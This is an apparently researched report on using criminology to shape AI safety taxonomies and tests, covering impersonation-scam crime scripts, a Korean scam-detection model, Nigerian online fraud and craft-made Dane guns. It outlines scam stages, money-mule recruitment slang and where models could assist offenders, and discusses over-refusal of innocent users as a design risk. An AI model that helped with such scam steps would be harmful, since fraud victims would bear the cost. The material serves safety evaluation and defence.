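Dutch criminologists, for example, used 93 court transcripts from 45 cases to write a crime script for phishing for bank details in the Netherlands. They found two main methods. In one, offenders steal a victim's bank card and PIN. In the other, they obtain personal data and the codes that confirm transfers, then send the money to other people's accounts or persuade the victim to send it. These methods had changed little in recent years, though they seemed to be getting less technical.

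That finding may partly reflect the reliance on court files, because technically skilled offenders may be better at staying out of court. Courts also focus more on who took the money than on who drafted the text messages, so the files probably have the least detail on the steps where a language model would be most useful. Cornish recommended also asking offenders about failed and abandoned attempts, but researchers would still have to find them. For a new use of AI, developers may need what Borrion calls a "potential" script, which describes a hypothetical crime, so it depends on its writer's imagination.

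### A false official, step by step

The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet* (2023), a review of published fraud scripts, found that different frauds shared three elements: offenders communicate with the victim, recruit helpers and use money mules, who let criminals pass stolen money through their accounts. A caller who impersonates an official may need all three. Asia Business Daily's *Damage from January to August Nearly Matches Last Year's Total* reports that South Korean voice-phishing gangs generally have a boss, managers who train the staff, a call centre and people who collect the money.

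The table follows such a call at a general level.

| Step | What varies by country | Could an AI model help the offender? | Which safeguard could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Which personal records are public or have leaked | Yes, by sorting and summarising data | Model's privacy rules; data-protection law |
| Adopt an official role | Which offices people trust or fear, and what their documents look like | Yes, with official wording or false paperwork | Model's rules on impersonation and forgery |
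| Make contact | Language, and whether officials normally call, text or write | Yes, with translation or a synthetic voice | Telephone company's checks; scam detection on the phone |
| Build pressure | What real officials may demand | Yes, by drafting replies to doubts | Warnings during the call; accurate answers if the target asks a chatbot |
| Obtain money or access | How people pay, and how banks confirm payments | A little, since the target does most of the work | Bank's delays and confirmation checks |
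| Move the money | Which accounts or couriers criminals can use | Yes, with advertisements for mules | Bank's monitoring; model's fraud rules, if they cover local slang |

Scammers can tell victims much the same story but collect the money in different ways. *Din pakke er klar til afhentning* (Pham and Nielsen, 2023), a Danish master's thesis, describes callers who have victims' bank cards collected from their homes and others who get victims to move money to a supposedly safe account. It attributes the scams' success largely to Danes' trust in the authorities and in each other. In South Korea, criminals have driven victims around in fake investigation cars and taken cash from them in person, according to Asia Business Daily's *Brazen Voice Phishing Scammer... Started Losing Money on the Spot*. In Britain, digital banks and other newer payment firms receive a disproportionate share of transfers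 from known money mules, according to *Following the Fraud* by the security think tank RUSI, which used Lloyds Bank data.

AI developers control only some of these safeguards. A model can refuse to forge a summons, but it cannot delay a transfer. A chatbot's advice to a worried target can also depend on the country. "Hang up and call the real office" is sensible almost anywhere, but a user in South Korea also needs to be told to call from a different phone. GSMA's *Real-time on-device vishing detection and anti-deepvoice protection* notes that South Korean criminals often take over a victim's phone before any money moves. Some of their apps redirect outgoing calls, so the victim could end up talking to the scammers again.

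One scam call can also fall under several entries in a taxonomy. In AILuminate, profiling the target would probably come under privacy and deceiving them under nonviolent crimes. If developers labelled each test item by step as well as by category, they might find that a model refuses to write threats but readily forges a summons, a difference that a single fraud score would hide.

Some AI evaluators already divide fraud into steps. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) uses six stages: planning, gathering intelligence, falsification, engaging the target, evasion and scaling. Its researchers drew these from British fraud law and an analysis of incidents, and considered how a model could assist with each. None of the six specifically covers moving the money afterwards, so a test based on them could easily omit requests to recruit money mules,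 which depend heavily on local banks and slang.

### When harmless requests form a harmful sequence

Some Dutch criminals recruit young people as money mules with the slogan "Orange and green wanted!" Leukfeldt (2024), in *Meer dan alleen een goed idee*, a lecture on cybercrime, explained that the colours are those of two big banks' cards. The recruiters want the cards and PINs so that they can move money stolen through phishing. A chatbot asked to make the slogan catchier might assume the request was harmless.

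Other requests are ambiguous even to a local expert. Suppose someone asks how South Korean prosecutors summon a suspect, how to greet someone formally on the phone in Korean, and how quickly a bank can reverse a transfer. A law student might ask the first question, a new receptionist the second, and someone who mistyped an account number the third. A person who asks all three in one afternoon looks more like someone preparing a scam.

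But that person could be the scammer's target. Somebody who has just had a call from a supposed prosecutor has good reason to ask what prosecutors can do by phone and whether the bank can reverse a payment, and refusing to answer would help the scammer. Testers who use crime scripts therefore need benign versions of whole conversations as well as of single requests.

Scammers are also rare among a chatbot's users. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning such a call, and the suspicious sequence is 1,000 times as common among these users as among everyone else. Then only about one in a hundred users who follow the sequence is a scammer, and a model that blocked them all would mostly block innocent people. A more sensible approach would be to keep answering factual questions and refuse requests with little innocent use, such as lines to stop a frightened person from hanging up. Even this fails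 if the offender spreads the requests over several accounts or models, because then no single system receives the whole sequence.

Real sequences are also messier than the table, and crime scripts are often criticised as too linear. Borrion and colleagues acknowledge that they had in mind a single offender following a linear sequence, and that their rules may need to change for crimes with several participants, branches or loops. *Examining the cyclical nature of crimes* addresses part of this problem with a looped script for data theft from organisations, based on interviews with cybersecurity experts.

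Cornish never thought offenders followed a fixed order. His example was a gang that steals a car, conceals it, disguises it, markets it and disposes of it. With two methods for each of the five steps, there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to commit the crime.

The same arithmetic applies to testing. Ten prompts could cover every method once, but covering every complete route would take 32 conversations. With three methods per step, the totals rise to 15 prompts and 243 conversations. Testers can therefore cover every method at each step, but they will have to sample the complete routes.

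### ScriptMind

Crime scripts can also help a model recognise a scam while it is happening. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) used GPT-4o to sort messages from the chat app Line into seven stages of a romance scam, with the user's earlier messages as context. In a more detailed experiment, Kim, Kim and colleagues (*SCRIPTMIND*, 2026) trained ScriptMind, a South Korean system for telephone scams, to predict what the scammer would say next.

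The researchers used call records released by the Korean National Police Agency from 571 cases in which scammers impersonated prosecutors. The records contained 48,229 utterances. The researchers labelled scammers' utterances by intention, such as giving a false identity or checking whether the target knew about a certain bank account. To separate scripted behaviour from improvisation, they compared how often one intention followed another with how often this would happen by chance.

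Kim and colleagues then made 22,712 training examples, half from the scams and half from conversations in which a real police officer issues a summons. Given part of a conversation, a model had to decide whether it was a scam, predict the scammer's next line and explain the intention behind it. They trained several small open models on this task and compared them with commercial models without this training. Another language model scored the predictions and explanations, and its scores correlated strongly with those of two human experts.

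| Model | Detection accuracy | Next line | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEVE-Korean 10.8B, before training | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| EEVE-Korean 10.8B, after training | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.73 |

Kim and colleagues report that the trained model has a 13% advantage over GPT-4o. This seems to be an average across the three scores in the table and a second measure of detection. Most of the advantage comes from predicting the next line. The trained model was right 98% of the time when detecting the scam, compared with 90% for GPT-4o.

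The commercial models' detection errors were nearly all false alarms. GPT-4o missed almost no scams, but false alarms made up 10% of its verdicts. If half the test conversations were genuine, as in the training data, it mistook about one real police call in five for a scam. The best of the trained models made that mistake about one time in fifty. Much of the benefit of training may therefore have come from learning what a real summons sounds like, and the benign examples may have mattered as much as the crime script.

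The comparison doesn't isolate the script's contribution. A model trained on the same conversations with only the labels "scam" and "genuine" might have detected the scams just as well. The commercial models are also several generations old, and all the genuine conversations follow one scenario. Kim and colleagues accept that their results apply only to Korean telephone scams of this type. Kang, Choi and colleagues, in *Towards Safer Calls for Everyone*, tested open models on more varied voice-phishing conversations and found them still poor at recognising the structure of the dialogue.

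Kim and colleagues also played a five-stage scam call to 98 people. One group received ScriptMind's predictions throughout, another received a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and a control group received nothing. In every group, suspicion was lowest while the caller was setting up a supposedly recorded investigation, and it jumped when the caller asked for financial information. Average suspicion at that point was 6.27 with ScriptMind, 6.00 with the single warning and 5.23 with no help. By the final stage, the averages had fallen to 5.73, 5.63 and 4.43.

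These averages hardly support the researchers' conclusion that continuous predictions work better than a single warning. ScriptMind led the single warning by only 0.1 at the end, and most of the gap was between people who had some help and people who had none. Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between the single warning and no help, but the warning came only at the fourth stage, so a comparison over the whole call would understate its effect. The participants also knew that the caller might be a scammer, which made them unusually suspicious from the start.

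### How quickly scripts date

A crime script can become outdated soon after researchers write it. In South Korea, the share of voice-phishing cases in which victims handed over money in person rose from 7.5% to 77%, according to Asia Business Daily. After that rise, a script that ended with a bank transfer would have missed most cases. The newspaper later reported that messages from scammers posing as relatives and friends had become prominent, whereas most earlier scams had involved fake officials or loan offers.

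But scammers kept impersonating officials. Asia Business Daily's *Crime Takes No Holidays... 40,000 Voice-Phishing Cases Over Six Holiday Seasons* attributed more than 70% of losses from voice phishing around the main Korean holidays to scammers who impersonated institutions. A developer who had deleted the false prosecutor as outdated would have left out one of the most expensive scams in the country.

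It makes sense to record the local versions of each step separately, with a date and a source, so that a team can replace the payment step without rewriting the rest. Payment methods and recruiters' slang may need checking every few months.

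## What do studies of West African online fraud add to the category "fraud"?

Nigerians call online fraud "Yahoo-Yahoo" and the people who commit it "Yahoo Boys". The name dates from the mid-2000s, when most of them contacted victims through Yahoo's email and messaging services. An older name, "419", comes from the section of Nigeria's Criminal Code that deals with fraud. The classic version is advance-fee fraud, in which the victim pays a small sum in the hope of receiving a much larger one. Fraudsters now put more effort into befriending people on Facebook and dating sites. Ghanaians call their own version "Sakawa", a word that also suggests the use of ritual to get rich.

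Few regional crimes have attracted as much research as West African online fraud. Scholars have interviewed fraudsters, spiritualists and anti-fraud officers, and have analysed court files and song lyrics. Most of the detailed work comes from Nigeria, and much of it tries to explain why young men become fraudsters. For a harm taxonomy, the narrower question is whether a model or a grader would misread certain requests without this knowledge.

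### Fraud on a university campus

In *Social Organization of Internet Fraud among University Undergraduates in Nigeria*, Tade and Aliyu (2011) interviewed 20 Yahoo Boys at the University of Ibadan, recruited through an informant who knew the campus fraudsters. They also held three focus groups of six people each.

The students tended to specialise. One started in his first year by posing online as a wealthy man looking for a wife, then moved to phishing for bank details. Others placed fake job advertisements and charged applicants a fee, or sent messages in a phone company's name about prizes that didn't exist. When the public learned about one method, the students switched to another.

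Friends brought newcomers into the business and used their police contacts to get them released after an arrest. The money usually came through a bank or a transfer service such as Western Union. Several students said it helped to know a bank employee who would pay out the money without alerting the authorities and take a share.

Tade and Aliyu put much of the blame on unemployment, which stood at 23.9% in Nigeria in 2011. Their interviewees expected to be unemployed after graduating. One compared Yahoo Boys to the militants of the Niger Delta, saying both were protesting against an unfair distribution of wealth, and added that online fraud was better than armed robbery. But another said that many campus fraudsters were the sons of rich and influential people, including politicians, a senior police officer and professors at the same university. These students had alternatives to fraud, though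 fear of unemployment may have influenced them too.

Interviews with 20 people can show how a network operates, but not how common it is. Tade and Aliyu nevertheless write that most students in higher education are thinking about quick money, which nothing in their data supports. Offenders also boast, and the researchers repeat as fact one offender's rather unlikely claim to have software that could find the account numbers of people who had used a cash machine.

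### "Digital" and "analogue" fraudsters

Anti-fraud officers describe a more divided group. *The bifurcation of the Nigerian cybercriminals* (Lazarus and Okolorie, 2019) reports interviews with 26 investigators and 14 prosecuting lawyers from the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission (EFCC), Nigeria's main anti-fraud agency. Okolorie, who also worked for the EFCC, conducted the interviews between September 2017 and January 2018.

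Many of the officers divided Yahoo Boys into two types. "Analogue" fraudsters have little education, send out thousands of emails hoping for a reply, and often rely on *juju*, or spiritual power. "Digital" fraudsters have usually been to university. They commission software for particular jobs and know senior technical staff in the banks, one of whom might take 15% of a transaction for helping it through. They also launder money through music labels, according to two of the investigators.

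Between 26 and 30 of the 40 officers supported each part of this division, but their answers were not independent, because the officers worked for one agency, probably knew many of the same cases, and were talking to a colleague. The researchers also sorted the answers under themes taken from earlier studies. All 40 officers said online fraudsters were exclusively young men, yet Tade and Aliyu had met a woman who learned online fraud from a former boyfriend and had her own contacts in the banks. Lazarus and Okolorie accept that their account is "top-down" and that officers can be prejudiced about the people they arrest.

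### Ritual and moral justification

Some fraudsters combine computer skills with spiritual practices, a mixture known as "Yahoo Plus". Tade (2013) described it as a new phenomenon in *A spiritual dimension to cybercrime in Nigeria*. *Spirituality in Cybercrime (Yahoo Yahoo) Activities among Youths in South West Nigeria* drew on interviews with fraudsters and spiritualists, and on focus groups of people aged 18 to 35. It found that spirituality had high cultural relevance to success in life and to online fraud.

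The EFCC officers reported finding amulets in flats they had searched, and victims' photographs on private altars. They said some fraudsters put a victim's picture under the laptop while they chat, which is supposed to make the victim obey. Others use rituals to avoid the EFCC's attention.

Lazarus and Okolorie urge researchers to look for traces of "spiritual manipulation" that normal social science ignores. They also suggest that a fraudster who believes he has power over a victim may write in a more commanding tone. This is plausible, but they have no messages to test it with. A photograph kept under a laptop is useful evidence to an investigator, but it has no effect on the person pictured.

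Popular music is another source of justification. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Lazarus, 2018) analysed lyrics by 18 Nigerian hip-hop artists for what the psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement. The term covers the ways people avoid condemning themselves for what they know is wrong, such as by blaming the victim. The songs often glamorise fraud and call the victim a *maga*, or gullible person. In Ghana, some fraudsters present their work as compensation for colonialism and describe Western victims as descendants of the colonisers.

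Lyrics are weak evidence of what fraudsters think, since musicians write to sell songs. They are better evidence that ordinary listeners know the slang.

### Fraud training houses

In the 1980s and 1990s, Nigerian fraudsters ran "business centres", where a "chairman" hired secretaries and recruited junior scammers to send letters and faxes. Their modern successors are fraud training houses, which fraudsters call "Hustle Kingdoms". *Pathways, pressure, and profit* (2025) was the first empirical study of one. It drew on EFCC files from the prosecution of the owner and students, supplemented by field notes and informal conversations with officials.

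The house was a five-bedroom duplex in Akwa Ibom, in southern Nigeria. According to a summary by the University of the Western Cape, most recruits were between 16 and 23 and joined through friends, relatives or acquaintances. Recruits paid no fees. The owner gave them food, shelter and lessons in romance scams, business email compromise and breaking into social-media accounts, and took a cut of what they later earned.

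These recruits don't fit the officers' two types very well. Most had only a secondary education, which should have made them "analogue", but they were learning a fraud against companies that the officers would probably have considered "digital". A training house may give recruits some of the skills and contacts that others got at university.

Hustle Kingdoms, West African cybercrime academies, can also be hard to leave. *Degrees of entrapment in Hustle Kingdoms* (Lazarus, Soares and Button, 2026) uses conviction files to examine how freely recruits took part. Lazarus reports in The African Mirror's *Forced labour in West African cybercrime academies* that recruits were not locked in, but could go out only for approved purposes and could not contact anyone outside. The chairman withheld money and information about earnings. He also used juju oaths and swore that disobedience would bring lasting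 spiritual harm on recruits and their families.

Lazarus and colleagues conclude that courts should stop treating every recruit as either a willing offender or a trafficked victim, and recognise degrees of coercion in between. The argument is sensible, but much of the evidence comes from statements in criminal proceedings, where recruits had good reason to stress the threats. Nigerian sex-trafficking networks in Europe have used similar oaths, which makes the accounts more credible. It is still unclear from the files how many other training houses work this way.

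Some criminal groups are run less strictly. Lazarus has also studied testimony from a business email fraudster linked to Black Axe, a Nigerian confraternity, and found that roles were flexible and there was no rigid hierarchy. Ghanaian fraudsters seem more likely to work independently.

Recruiters can also disguise their purpose. *The Weaponization of Football Dreams in Human Trafficking Schemes* describes how traffickers lured Ghanaians to Nigeria with fake football academies and trials. It compares these schemes with fraud training houses because both exploit young people's hopes of a better life.

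This literature comes from a small group of authors. Lazarus wrote or co-wrote most of the recent studies, and EFCC staff co-wrote several of them. One of these, *Examining fifty cases of convicted online romance fraud offenders* (Soares and Lazarus, 2024), relies on the agency's own files, and Soares works in its legal and prosecution department. The files contain details that outsiders could not get, but they cover only people whom the EFCC caught and convicted. When several of these papers agree, it may be because they draw on the same agency.

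### Ibrahim's typology

The best-known theoretical contribution is a 2016 typology by Suleman Ibrahim, who changed his surname to Lazarus in 2017, as *Establishing the Particularities of Cybercrime in Nigeria* (Lazarus, 2020) explains. The later papers cite both names side by side, so readers can easily mistake one scholar for two.

The typology sorts cybercrimes by their main motive:

- *Socioeconomic* crimes, such as online fraud, are for money.
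- *Psychosocial* crimes, such as cyberstalking and revenge pornography, are meant to cause distress.
- *Geopolitical* crimes, such as cyber espionage, involve agents of states or industries.

Ibrahim argued against typologies that sort crimes by technology. A common one separates offences that require a computer, such as spreading a virus, from older offences that computers make easier. This puts romance fraud and cyberstalking in the same group, although the fraudster wants money and the stalker wants to frighten somebody. Ibrahim thought such typologies obscured the situation in Nigeria, where "cybercrime" overwhelmingly means fraud, and had contributed to misleading international rankings in which Nigeria seemed to be a leader in every kind of cybercrime.

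*Experiences of local victims of Yahoo Boys' socio-economic cybercrimes in Nigeria*, a 2025 survey, seems to support him. About 65% of its participants had been victims of cybercrime, and the researchers classified every incident as socioeconomic. But as the title indicates, they set out to study socioeconomic crime, and some participants had probably been harassed online too. Said and Sani's West African test scenarios include electoral interference, which would be a geopolitical crime if a state were behind it.

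Crimes are also hard to categorize by motive. Ibrahim's own table puts hacking and cyberterrorism under all three headings and extortion under two. He classified crimes by the offender's main benefit and the victim's main loss, but these don't always match. In sextortion, an offender threatens to publish sexual images unless the victim pays. The offender wants money, but the victim may suffer far more from fear and shame than from the payment. Lazarus (2019), in *Just married*, developed the typology further and argued that psychosocial crimes may affect men and women more differently than socioeconomic ones do. That is a good reason to count their victims separately, but it doesn't settle where sextortion belongs.

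AI developers mostly don't make the mistake that Ibrahim's typology was meant to correct, since JailbreakBench and AILuminate already separate fraud from harassment and hate. The typology also puts nearly all of Yahoo-Yahoo into one category, as those benchmarks do. Its broader argument, that a list written in one part of the world can leave out what matters in another, is more useful than its three categories. That argument needs examples, which the interviews and court files can supply.

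### Do West African fraudsters use AI?

Online fraudsters very likely use chatbots, which are cheap and widely available, because online fraud involves a lot of writing. Lazarus and Okolorie thought that successful fraudsters needed technical expertise and good English, and a language model can provide a fair amount of both. If their division of fraudsters is right, AI should help the "analogue" group most, because its members have the most to gain from better writing.

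None of that is evidence of AI use. The interviews with students and EFCC officers took place years before ChatGPT existed. The training-house cases are more recent, but neither Lazarus's article in The African Mirror nor the university's summary mentions AI among the things recruits learned. A training house could have used AI without anyone recording it, especially if investigators were not looking for it.

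Broader claims are easier to find. Ajibade (2025), a study of online advance-fee fraud in the Nigerian city of Ilorin, describes the crime as "presently amplified" by AI and deepfakes, but its summary presents this as a general trend and gives no case. INTERPOL's estimate for AI-enabled crime, mentioned earlier, covers every kind of cybercrime across Africa, so it doesn't show how often West African fraudsters used chatbots or whether the chatbots made any difference.

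Better evidence would include a suspect's prompts and the model's outputs. Police could find these on a seized phone, and AI companies can find them in the records of accounts they ban. But a log might show only that a suspect used the model to correct the grammar of a message that would have worked anyway. A developer who wants to test for Yahoo-Yahoo doesn't need this evidence first, since the fraud is well documented and the tests cost little to run. If a model fails such a test, that shows only that it could help a fraudster, not that fraudsters depend on it.

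### Testing the studies against general lists

The table compares what researchers found with the general lists described earlier, mainly AILuminate and JailbreakBench.

| Activity in the studies | Does a general category cover it? | What would local knowledge add? |
|---|---|---|
| Romance fraud and business email compromise | Yes, as fraud or nonviolent crime | Almost nothing if the request mentions deception |
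| Fake job advertisements and phone-company prizes | Yes | Test items that look like ordinary business writing |
| Payments to bank insiders | Yes, as financial crime | Examples of how an insider's help may sound |
| Laundering through a music label | Yes, as money laundering | Little, if the request mentions hiding the money's source |
| Songs that celebrate fraudsters | Yes, if the grader treats them as endorsing crime | Little, because the same problem occurs elsewhere |
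| Oaths that keep recruits from leaving | Only if "coercion" includes spiritual threats | A clearer definition, and examples |
| Rituals over a victim's photograph | No | Nothing, unless the ritual injures somebody |

These studies do not require a developer to change the definition of fraud. A request to impersonate a company director and persuade an accountant to pay a false invoice is just as harmful from Leeds as from Lagos, and so is a request to invent a lonely engineer who needs money for a flight. A model that helps with either has a general problem with fraud, which adding a Nigerian entry to its taxonomy would not fix.

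Much of the sociology is irrelevant to a safeguard too. A model can't determine whether a user went to university or why he needs the money, and it shouldn't answer differently if he says that the victim's country owes Africa reparations. The ritual practices, the most distinctive part of the literature, hardly matter here, because a model that writes an incantation for a fraudster gives him no practical help with the fraud. If a ritual required someone to hurt another person, the usual rules on violence would apply.

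The real gap is in the examples, particularly those with Nigerian victims. Foreign news about Yahoo Boys tends to feature foreign victims, so a test writer who relied on it would probably produce romance scams and fake invoices. The 2025 survey of local victims gives a very different picture:

| Type of fraud | Share of reported incidents |
|---|---|
| E-banking and payment cards | 58.6% |
| Identity theft | 11.1% |
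| Job scams | 10.9% |
| Cryptocurrency scams | 10.6% |
| Goods that never arrived | 4.8% |
| Phishing | 4.0% |

Romance fraud isn't on the list. The sample was 65% male and included many master's students, so these percentages don't describe Nigeria as a whole, and students may be unusually exposed to job scams. Even so, a test set built around foreign victims would probably underrepresent the people who live closest to the offenders. Police files would not fully correct this, because only 38.7% of the victims had reported the crime to the authorities.

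Local examples would be useful for job scams, because someone who asks a model for a job advertisement with an application fee might be a fraudster or a badly advised employer. A reviewer who knows the Nigerian job market could say whether genuine employers ever charge such fees, and so whether the model should refuse, ask a question or write the advertisement with a warning. The examples could also include benign requests, such as advertisements for ordinary vacancies and real phone-company promotions. Without these, a model might add to the stigma that Nigerians already face.

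Slang needs similar care. A grader who doesn't know that a *maga* is a fraud victim could easily approve a message about getting one to pay. But Tade and Aliyu noted that people had begun to use the word for any gullible person, and it appears in popular songs. A filter that blocked the word would also block a lot of teasing between friends.

A grader who strictly applied AILuminate's rule against endorsing crime could fail a song for a cheerful verse about a fraudster's payday. That would be an odd way to treat a musician in Lagos who wants to write in a mainstream style. The same problem arises with American rappers who boast about drug dealing. A general rule that separates artistic work from practical help would deal with both cases.

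The oaths come closest to falling outside the existing categories. JailbreakBench has no heading for forced labour or trafficking, so a request for an oath to frighten a recruit into staying would have to go under something like harassment. AILuminate's nonviolent crimes category includes personal crimes, which could cover it, but a grader who associates coercion with physical confinement and confiscated passports may mistake the request for folklore. The simplest fix is to state in the definition that threats of spiritual harm count when someone uses them to control another person. A separate category for juju would be a mistake, because many West Africans use it for healing and protection.

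A recruit who has sworn such an oath might also ask a chatbot whether it is safe to leave. A model that has learned to associate juju with fraud could refuse to answer. One without information about juju might reply that magic isn't real, which is unlikely to reassure a recruit who believes their family is in danger. To be useful, the chatbot would need to take the recruit's fear seriously, explain that the chairman is using that fear to control them, and help them find somebody they trust outside the house.

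## What do studies of locally made weapons show about where a category should begin and end?

Blacksmiths in West Africa have made guns by hand for centuries. Hunters carry these guns, chiefs and warriors fire them at weddings and burials, villagers defend their homes with them, and robbers use them. The best-known type is the Dane gun, a simple long gun loaded through the muzzle. The fraud category mostly fits West African fraud but lacks examples of it. Dane guns also make it hard to decide where a weapons category should begin and end, because a Nigerian may legally own one but faces at least ten years in prison for making one.

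### Improvised, craft-made and converted weapons

"Homemade gun" can mean several things. *Beyond State Control* (Hays and Jenzen-Jones, 2018), a global study for the Small Arms Survey, distinguishes improvised from craft-made weapons by the skill and tools the maker needs, and treats converted weapons as a separate but related group.

| Kind | What it is | What the maker needs most |
|---|---|---|
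| Improvised | A crude weapon, often single-shot, that performs much worse than a factory model | Very little |
| Craft-made | A closer approximation of a factory weapon, usually from a small workshop | Skill and specialised tools |
| Converted | A non-lethal device that someone has made lethal, or a deactivated gun that someone has restored | A suitable device to start with |

A Dane gun is as simple as many improvised weapons, but its maker is usually a trained blacksmith. A chatbot's written instructions would probably be most useful to a novice who wants an improvised weapon and least useful to someone who grew up in the trade. *Between Tradition and the Law* (Joly and Shaban, 2023) reports that 35 of 50 gunsmiths and blacksmiths in focus groups in Sierra Leone said they were illiterate. Still, Hays and Jenzen-Jones found that online videos and shared expertise were helping people make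 more sophisticated weapons, so lack of skill may not be a barrier for long.

A more recent study for the UN's disarmament research institute, *Unregulated Production* (Vecchioni, 2024), uses "craft" more broadly to include every weapon made outside industry, even converted and 3D-printed ones. Of the 80 governments that answered its survey, 58 reported that people made or used such weapons in their country. This is good evidence that the problem is global, but the definition puts Ghanaian blacksmiths in the same category as Australians who 3D-print weapons.

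Some crime figures also combine these groups. Hays and Jenzen-Jones report that about 80% of guns used in crime in the United Kingdom in 2011 and 2012 were improvised, craft-made or converted, so the figure doesn't show what share were craft-made alone.

### Gunsmiths and their customers in Nigeria

*Handmade and Deadly* (Nowak and Gsell, 2018) is the most detailed study of the Nigerian trade. It draws on 82 interviews in four states and the capital, Abuja, between May and July 2017. The interviewees were 23 gunsmiths, 35 law-enforcement staff and 24 other people with relevant knowledge, such as traditional leaders. The researchers reached the gunsmiths through referrals, so the sample can't show how many gunsmiths Nigeria has.

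None of the 23 gunmakers had a licence, and 11 earned most of their income from guns. Some worked in hidden workshops far from their families. Others made guns for neighbours and said they would go back to making farm tools if the area became safer. Several saw their work as a service to the community.

When asked the main purpose of craft-made weapons, 42% of respondents named self-defence or community protection, 22% hunting and 9.5% ceremonies. Another 9.5% named crime, and the rest named armed conflict, political thuggery or "cultism", the Nigerian term for violent secret societies. These percentages count answers rather than guns, and some answers came from gunsmiths, who had good reason to play down sales to robbers.

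Price was a big attraction. A Dane gun cost about 10,000 naira, then $30. A craft-made copy of an AK-type rifle cost 45,000 to 60,000 naira, compared with 350,000 to 450,000 for a factory-made one on the black market. Nowak and Gsell write that factory weapons cost up to four times as much, but their figures for these rifles suggest a ratio of more than seven. They also give two quite different price ranges for craft-made pistols, so all the prices are rough.

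Demand for locally made weapons depended on local security. Gunsmiths in Adamawa reported a strong increase because of attacks by the Islamist group Boko Haram. Gunsmiths in Anambra, where policing had improved and they feared arrest, reported a strong decrease.

The trade has continued since then. Trust Radio's *How underground gunsmiths drive Nigeria’s insecurity* used media reports to count at least 18 raids on illegal gun workshops in six years, seven of them in Plateau State. A bandit leader said he had paid most of the price of a shipment from Plateau, which security agents then intercepted. In November 2025 a brigadier said 90% of the arrests pointed to criminal use. That figure is consistent with the earlier interviews, because soldiers are more likely to investigate a workshop that supplies bandits than one that supplies hunters.

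Many villages still rely on their own defenders. allAfrica's *Nigeria: Forgotten Vigilantes* (2026) describes an unregistered group of more than 200 volunteers in Zamfara State. Members sell grain and livestock to buy guns and ammunition, and their commander said that 28 to 30 of them had died since 2020.

### The Dane gun in Nigerian law

Nigeria's *Firearms Act* (1959), as archived in 2022, divides guns into three classes.

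| Class | Examples | Who may possess one | Penalty for illegal possession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Machine-guns, pistols, military rifles | Holders of a licence from the president | At least ten years in prison |
| Personal | Sporting rifles, simple shotguns | Holders of a licence from the national police chief | Up to five years |
| Muzzle-loading | Dane guns | Anyone, unless a local order requires a licence | A fine of 1,000 naira, two years in prison, or both |

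Nowak and Gsell state that owners of Dane guns need a licence, but the Act requires one only where a state's police commissioner, with the governor's consent, has issued an order. Even then, officials may refuse a licence only on specified grounds, such as the applicant's age or a recent conviction for violence.

Making or repairing a Dane gun requires a permit from the national police chief, and the minimum sentence for working without one is ten years. A hunter could therefore own a Dane gun legally while the blacksmith who repaired it without a permit was committing a serious crime. Of the 23 gunsmiths in the 2017 interviews, 11 knew nothing about these rules and only five knew that they could apply for permission.

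Joly and Shaban want West African laws to give more weight to a gun's firing mechanism, because it is one of the best indicators of how lethal the gun is. They found that most laws in the region neither define craft-made guns nor distinguish them from factory-made ones. Nigeria's Act already takes some account of the mechanism, with lenient rules for muzzle-loaders and a ban on pistols without a presidential licence, whether they are craft-made or factory-made.

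Officials don't apply the law consistently. In July 2026 the national police chief said that only the police were recognised to carry arms, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria: IGP Warns Against Illegal Bearing of Arms* (2026). But a vigilante commander in Plateau told Trust Radio that the police had licensed his group's guns in 2018. Some state-backed vigilantes have received pump-action guns, which the Act classes as prohibited. ISS Africa, a research institute, notes that the Zamfara government advised residents to get guns for protection.

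How the law is applied may also change. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, has proposed registering skilled gunsmiths and employing them in the state arms industry. All 23 gunsmiths in the earlier study said they would accept regulation. If licensing became common, many more people would have a legitimate reason to ask a chatbot about permits, serial numbers and sales records.

### One gun, several kinds of request

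| Request | Why someone might ask | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Do I need a licence for the Dane gun my father left me? | To obey the law | Explain the Act and suggest asking the state police about local orders |
| Why do people fire Dane guns at a chief's burial? | To understand a custom | Answer fully |
| How should I store a Dane gun away from my children? | To prevent an accident | Give ordinary safety advice |
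| How can I build a Dane gun? | To make a weapon, probably illegally | Refuse the instructions but explain the permit rules |

A general weapons category can fail on these requests in two ways. A grader who has never heard of a Dane gun might assume it is a Danish antique and approve the last answer along with the rest. A model trained to recognise "Dane gun" only from harmful requests might refuse all four. Some AI safety tests now include Dane guns, which helps with the first problem but could worsen the second if developers train on the harmful items alone.

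A taxonomy doesn't need a separate category for Dane guns. A general definition could forbid help with making, modifying or illegally obtaining a weapon, while allowing discussion of law, history and safe storage. The boundary would depend on what the user wants to do, and local examples could teach the model what a Dane gun is.

The hardest requests concern self-defence. *Nigeria: Left to Self-Defence* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that police in parts of northern Nigeria take days to respond. A villager there who asks how to repair a Dane gun before the next attack may have no criminal purpose, but repairing it without a permit is still a crime. A model can refuse to give repair instructions and still help the village organise a warning system, treat the wounded or ask the authorities for protection. This will not feel like much help to someone who expects bandits that night. But if a model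 made exceptions for self-defence, bandits could get the same instructions by claiming to be villagers.

### What other regions have in common with Nigeria

Gun laws in Europe and poverty in Nigeria both encourage people to use improvised and craft-made weapons. Hays and Jenzen-Jones argue that strict laws have encouraged this in developed countries, while in developing countries the main reason is limited access to factory-made guns.

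Instructions also spread easily between countries. Copies of one British designer's homemade weapon have been found among biker gangs in Australia and terrorist groups in Indonesia. A model therefore needs no special information about Nigeria to refuse requests for construction plans.

The legitimate uses differ much more. Dane guns have a role in some burials, and some blacksmith families in Côte d'Ivoire claim to have armed a king, while converted pistols in Britain have little comparable tradition. Local knowledge helps a model notice online fraud requests that sound innocent, but with Dane guns it is at least as useful for recognising innocent requests that sound harmful.

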